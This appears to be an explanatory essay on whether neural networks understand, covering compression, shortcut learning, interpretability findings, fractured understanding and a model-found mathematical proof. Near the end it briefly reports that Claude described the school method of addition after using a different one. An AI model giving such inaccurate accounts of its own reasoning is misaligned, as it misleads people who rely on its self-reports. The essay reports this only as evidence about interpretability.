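Other philosophers don't think the definition of understanding needs to include an internal model. Robert Brandom says that students of mathematics should practise the moves until they master them, rather than wait for an "inner light" to go on. Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about, in both people and machines.

Queloz and Beckmann object that competence is hard to observe directly. We usually see only a few performances, mostly in routine conditions, and two students with the same marks may do very differently on unfamiliar problems. People therefore look for signs of a good internal model:

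- short explanations from general principles
- correct predictions of new data
- success on hard cases
- sensible answers to "what if" questions
- errors that follow a pattern instead of appearing at random.

This explains why we should care about how a system works when we have seen only some of its behaviour, but it doesn't refute the view that understanding is competence in every possible situation. Block's machine has that competence for any conversation of up to an hour, so the two sides disagree about whether it understands even when they agree on everything it does. The disagreement has little effect on judgements about real networks, because nobody can test them in every situation.

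### Text and meaning

The most sceptical position is that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, however much structure the text contains. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this in 2020. In a related paper from 2021, Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots".

Yetman quotes two sceptics, Bender and Koller, as saying that a model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of inputs and responses to reply coherently to new inputs. The colour experiment and the Othello network count against this, because the models in both cases handled inputs they couldn't have memorised.

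The sceptics' claim about meaning doesn't depend on whether a model memorises. They say a model could find every regularity in how people use the word "bridge" and still have nothing that connects the word to bridges. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to answer questions in Chinese. A common reply is that the person and the rule book together understand Chinese, even though the person alone doesn't.

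Freeborn assumes that an internal state can be about something in the world if the two are reliably connected and the system uses the connection. He doesn't try to prove this, and a sceptic can reject it. He also distinguishes understanding language from understanding the world that language describes, and evidence that a language model does the first needn't be evidence that it does the second.

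The objection is much weaker for modular addition. The network receives arbitrary symbols, but the task consists entirely of relations among those symbols, so there is little else to understand.

### What a blurry copy keeps

Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, mentioned in the first section, is also an argument against the claim that ChatGPT understands. In his view, the program seems original because it has lost the exact words of its sources and has to produce new ones. Compression would then explain why it appears to reason when it doesn't.

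Chiang also wrote that you can never get an exact quotation out of such a system, because it doesn't store the words. The experiments on *Harry Potter* showed that this is false for some texts. Sean Trott, whom Yetman cites, objects more generally that many theories of how people think also involve compressing experience into imperfect but useful representations, so lossy compression alone can't disqualify a machine from understanding.

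The comparison still raises the question of what the compression keeps. A JPEG file keeps broad areas of brightness and colour and drops fine detail, whether the picture shows a face or a wall. A different program might record that the picture shows a face turned to the left and discard the exact colours. Both are lossy, but only the second would help predict what we would see if the face turned.

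### Compressing the wrong structure

Compression can rely on very shallow structure. A program that makes zip files finds repeated strings and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Delétang and colleagues used an ordinary compressor of this kind to generate text, and the output was noisy because the compressor had captured only such patterns. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that it can exploit very different structures to shorten the same data.

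A second example comes from logic. People normally reason with several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single connective, A ↑ B, meaning "not both A and B", can replace them all. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

The basic vocabulary shrinks to one symbol, but the formulas grow. "A if and only if B" needs 12 letters and 11 strokes in Queloz and Beckmann's version. In terms of description length, L(M) has fallen and L(D|M) has risen. Anyone who used this system every day would soon abbreviate the common combinations and end up with the usual connectives again.

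Reducing the vocabulary is therefore a poor way to compress everyday reasoning, but it did show logicians how the connectives are related. Whether a compression adds to understanding depends on what someone is trying to understand.

Shortcuts are a more practical problem. Yetman describes work by McCoy and others on BERT, a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on whether the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "the dog chased the cat" implies "the cat chased the dog". The rule worked on common test sets but failed on sentences chosen to break it. BERT had found a real regularity in how people had written the examples.

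So a network can generalise to new examples, compress its data and exploit real structure without understanding what its designers wanted it to understand. Ordinary test data won't reveal this if the shortcut the network learned also works on them. The test has to break the link between the shortcut and the right answer, as Freeborn's robustness test is meant to do.

### Skill that people can't put into words

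Tacit skill creates the opposite difficulty for theories based on compression, because it seems to involve deep understanding that has no short description. A chess grandmaster can often see that a position is good without being able to say why, and Aristotle thought that practical wisdom couldn't be reduced to rules.

Queloz and Beckmann answer that an internal model needn't be in words. A wise person can handle new dilemmas without remembering every detail of past ones, which Queloz and Beckmann take as evidence of compression. Freeborn also accepts that understanding can be tacit, and gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations. The physicist's brain must have captured something about how balls move, though the skill would probably fail on the moon, where gravity is weaker.

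This answer again relies on inferring compression from generalisation, and it has the same weakness. A judge who remembered every past case in full, and was excellent at telling which one was most like the case at hand, might decide new cases well without having compressed the old ones. Some psychologists explain ordinary concepts in a similar way. According to exemplar theory, people classify things by comparing them with stored instances.

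Tacit skill is therefore weak evidence about compression, but it shows that we shouldn't require a network to explain what it does in general principles, since we don't require this of grandmasters.

### Human concepts and model concepts

If understanding were simply compression, better compression should mean better understanding. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human concepts with those of more than 40 language models, using 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories such as furniture and birds. Each word has a position in a model's internal space. A computer program grouped the words by position, and the researchers compared these groups with the human categories.

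The groups matched moderately well, averaging about 0.55 at the models' best layers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models matched people less well on which members of a category are typical. For most of them, the correlation with people's ratings of typicality, such as rating a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the words as

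bits needed to say which group a word is in + average squared distance from the centre of its group.

Naming a word's group takes one bit if eight words are split into two groups of four, and three bits if each word has its own group. More groups need more bits but reduce the distances within groups, and a lower total of bits and distances means a better balance. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because they are more flexible.

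The scoring made this result likely. It uses distances in the model's own space, and a program chose the model's groups to make those distances small. Human categories had no such advantage. The result may therefore reflect how the groups were made more than how efficiently people think.

The weak match on typicality doesn't depend on the scoring, and it suggests that a model can draw roughly the same category boundaries as people while arranging the members of each category differently. The compression score also had no clear relation to performance on a broad knowledge test (a correlation of −0.20). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that tighter compression is better understanding, although a score for 34 categories of words captures only a small part of what a model has compressed.

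### Equal behaviour, different mechanisms

Block's machine can't be built, but real systems can also behave identically while using different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) proves this with two small networks of noisy units, one with its units connected in loops and one that passes the signal along a single chain. Two steps after an input, the two networks have exactly the same probability of producing any given output.

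He and colleagues also proved how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. If the chance of a mistake must be at most α, the average number of trials is at least

ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the information that each trial gives against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. For a 5% chance of a mistake, ln(1/α) is about 3, so a trial worth 0.1 units of information would have to be repeated at least 30 times. If someone only sets the input of the two networks and reads the output at that delay, D is zero, and no number of trials is enough. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

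The difference can also arise through ordinary training. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

These results from real networks support Block's claim that a system's behaviour doesn't determine how it works. They don't show that one of the two small networks understands more than the other. Neither is a lookup table, and the proof covers only their outputs at one chosen delay. A difference in mechanism may be like the difference between us and Block's Martians. We still need an account of understanding to say which differences matter.

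### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a language model.

- **Conceptual understanding** means having one internal feature that connects many descriptions of the same thing. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
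- **State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting such features into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** means having a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts, such as the one that networks learn for modular addition.

The bridge experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't just correlated with the topic. A sceptic about meaning could still say that the feature tracks text about the bridge and pictures of it, rather than the bridge itself. But the tiers let us say what a particular model has and lacks. For example, the orbit networks that fit ellipses have learned a principle, but not Newton's law of gravitation.

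The tiers also don't replace cruder mechanisms. Language models, for example, use a mix of methods for addition, so the answer to "does this model understand arithmetic?" may differ from one sum to another.

### Fractured understanding

Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion by comparing networks with an ideal of scientific understanding. A theory that meets this ideal is written in explicit symbols, derives what we observe from something more basic, and covers many cases with a few principles. He argues that deep networks often understand their subjects in his thin sense but fall short of the ideal. Their internal variables don't match the natural ones, and their abilities are spread over many fragments, each reliable only in its own area. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

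One sign of a unified theory is that evidence for one part supports the others. When Newton's laws correctly predicted the path of a comet, that was also a reason to trust them about the moon. The narrow rules that language models use for arithmetic don't support each other in this way. If a neuron for results between 150 and 180 works well, we learn almost nothing about whether the neuron for even numbers does.

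If the hypothesis is right and a model's understanding is in fragments, we should expect it to solve some hard problems and fail at some easy ones. That would explain why the same models provoke opposite reactions. People who see a model solve a hard problem can't believe that it did so without understanding, until they see it fail at something easy and doubt that it understands anything.

Freeborn accepts that much human understanding is also fractured by this standard. A physicist's skill at catching a ball, for example, doesn't come from knowing mechanics. The difference between people and networks would then be partly one of degree, and nobody can test the hypothesis properly without a way to measure fracture. One possible measure is the share of a model's rules that follow from a short common description.

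### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest evidence against simple retrieval is that models have solved problems nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The training text contained no proof of the conjecture, because none existed yet. The models may have retrieved known lemmas and techniques, as human mathematicians do, but they couldn't have looked up a finished proof. This is stronger evidence against a lookup table than success on new photographs, which may closely resemble those in the training data.

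It also rules out blind search. A program that wrote out every possible text, shortest first, and sent each one to a proof checker would eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. It would need very little stored information but an impossible amount of time, the reverse of Block's machine. For a proof of 1,000 tokens, it might have to try 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts. Block quotes the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities to search. OpenAI's models found their proof in a feasible amount of time, so something in the system must have narrowed the search enormously.

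The search program is also a problem for the view that understanding is compression. It is short and can prove every provable theorem, yet few people would say it understands mathematics. A defender of the compression view would have to count a program's running time as well as its length.

The proof doesn't show how the models narrowed the search. They might have a general grasp of how waves behave, or a huge collection of narrow techniques for picking a promising next step, like the collection of rules for addition. Lean would accept the proof in either case, because it checks only the steps, not how the models found them. The result unifies a good deal of mathematics, since the conjecture implies two other central conjectures of analysis, but this doesn't show that the models' own knowledge is unified.

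Further questions to the models could help distinguish these possibilities. Mathematicians could change one assumption of the theorem and ask which steps of the proof still work, or check whether the models' mistakes on related problems follow a pattern. Asking the models how they found the proof would be less useful, because Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one. Researchers would have to trace the search inside the models to find out what guided it, and so far they have done such tracing only for much simpler tasks, such as adding 36 and 59.
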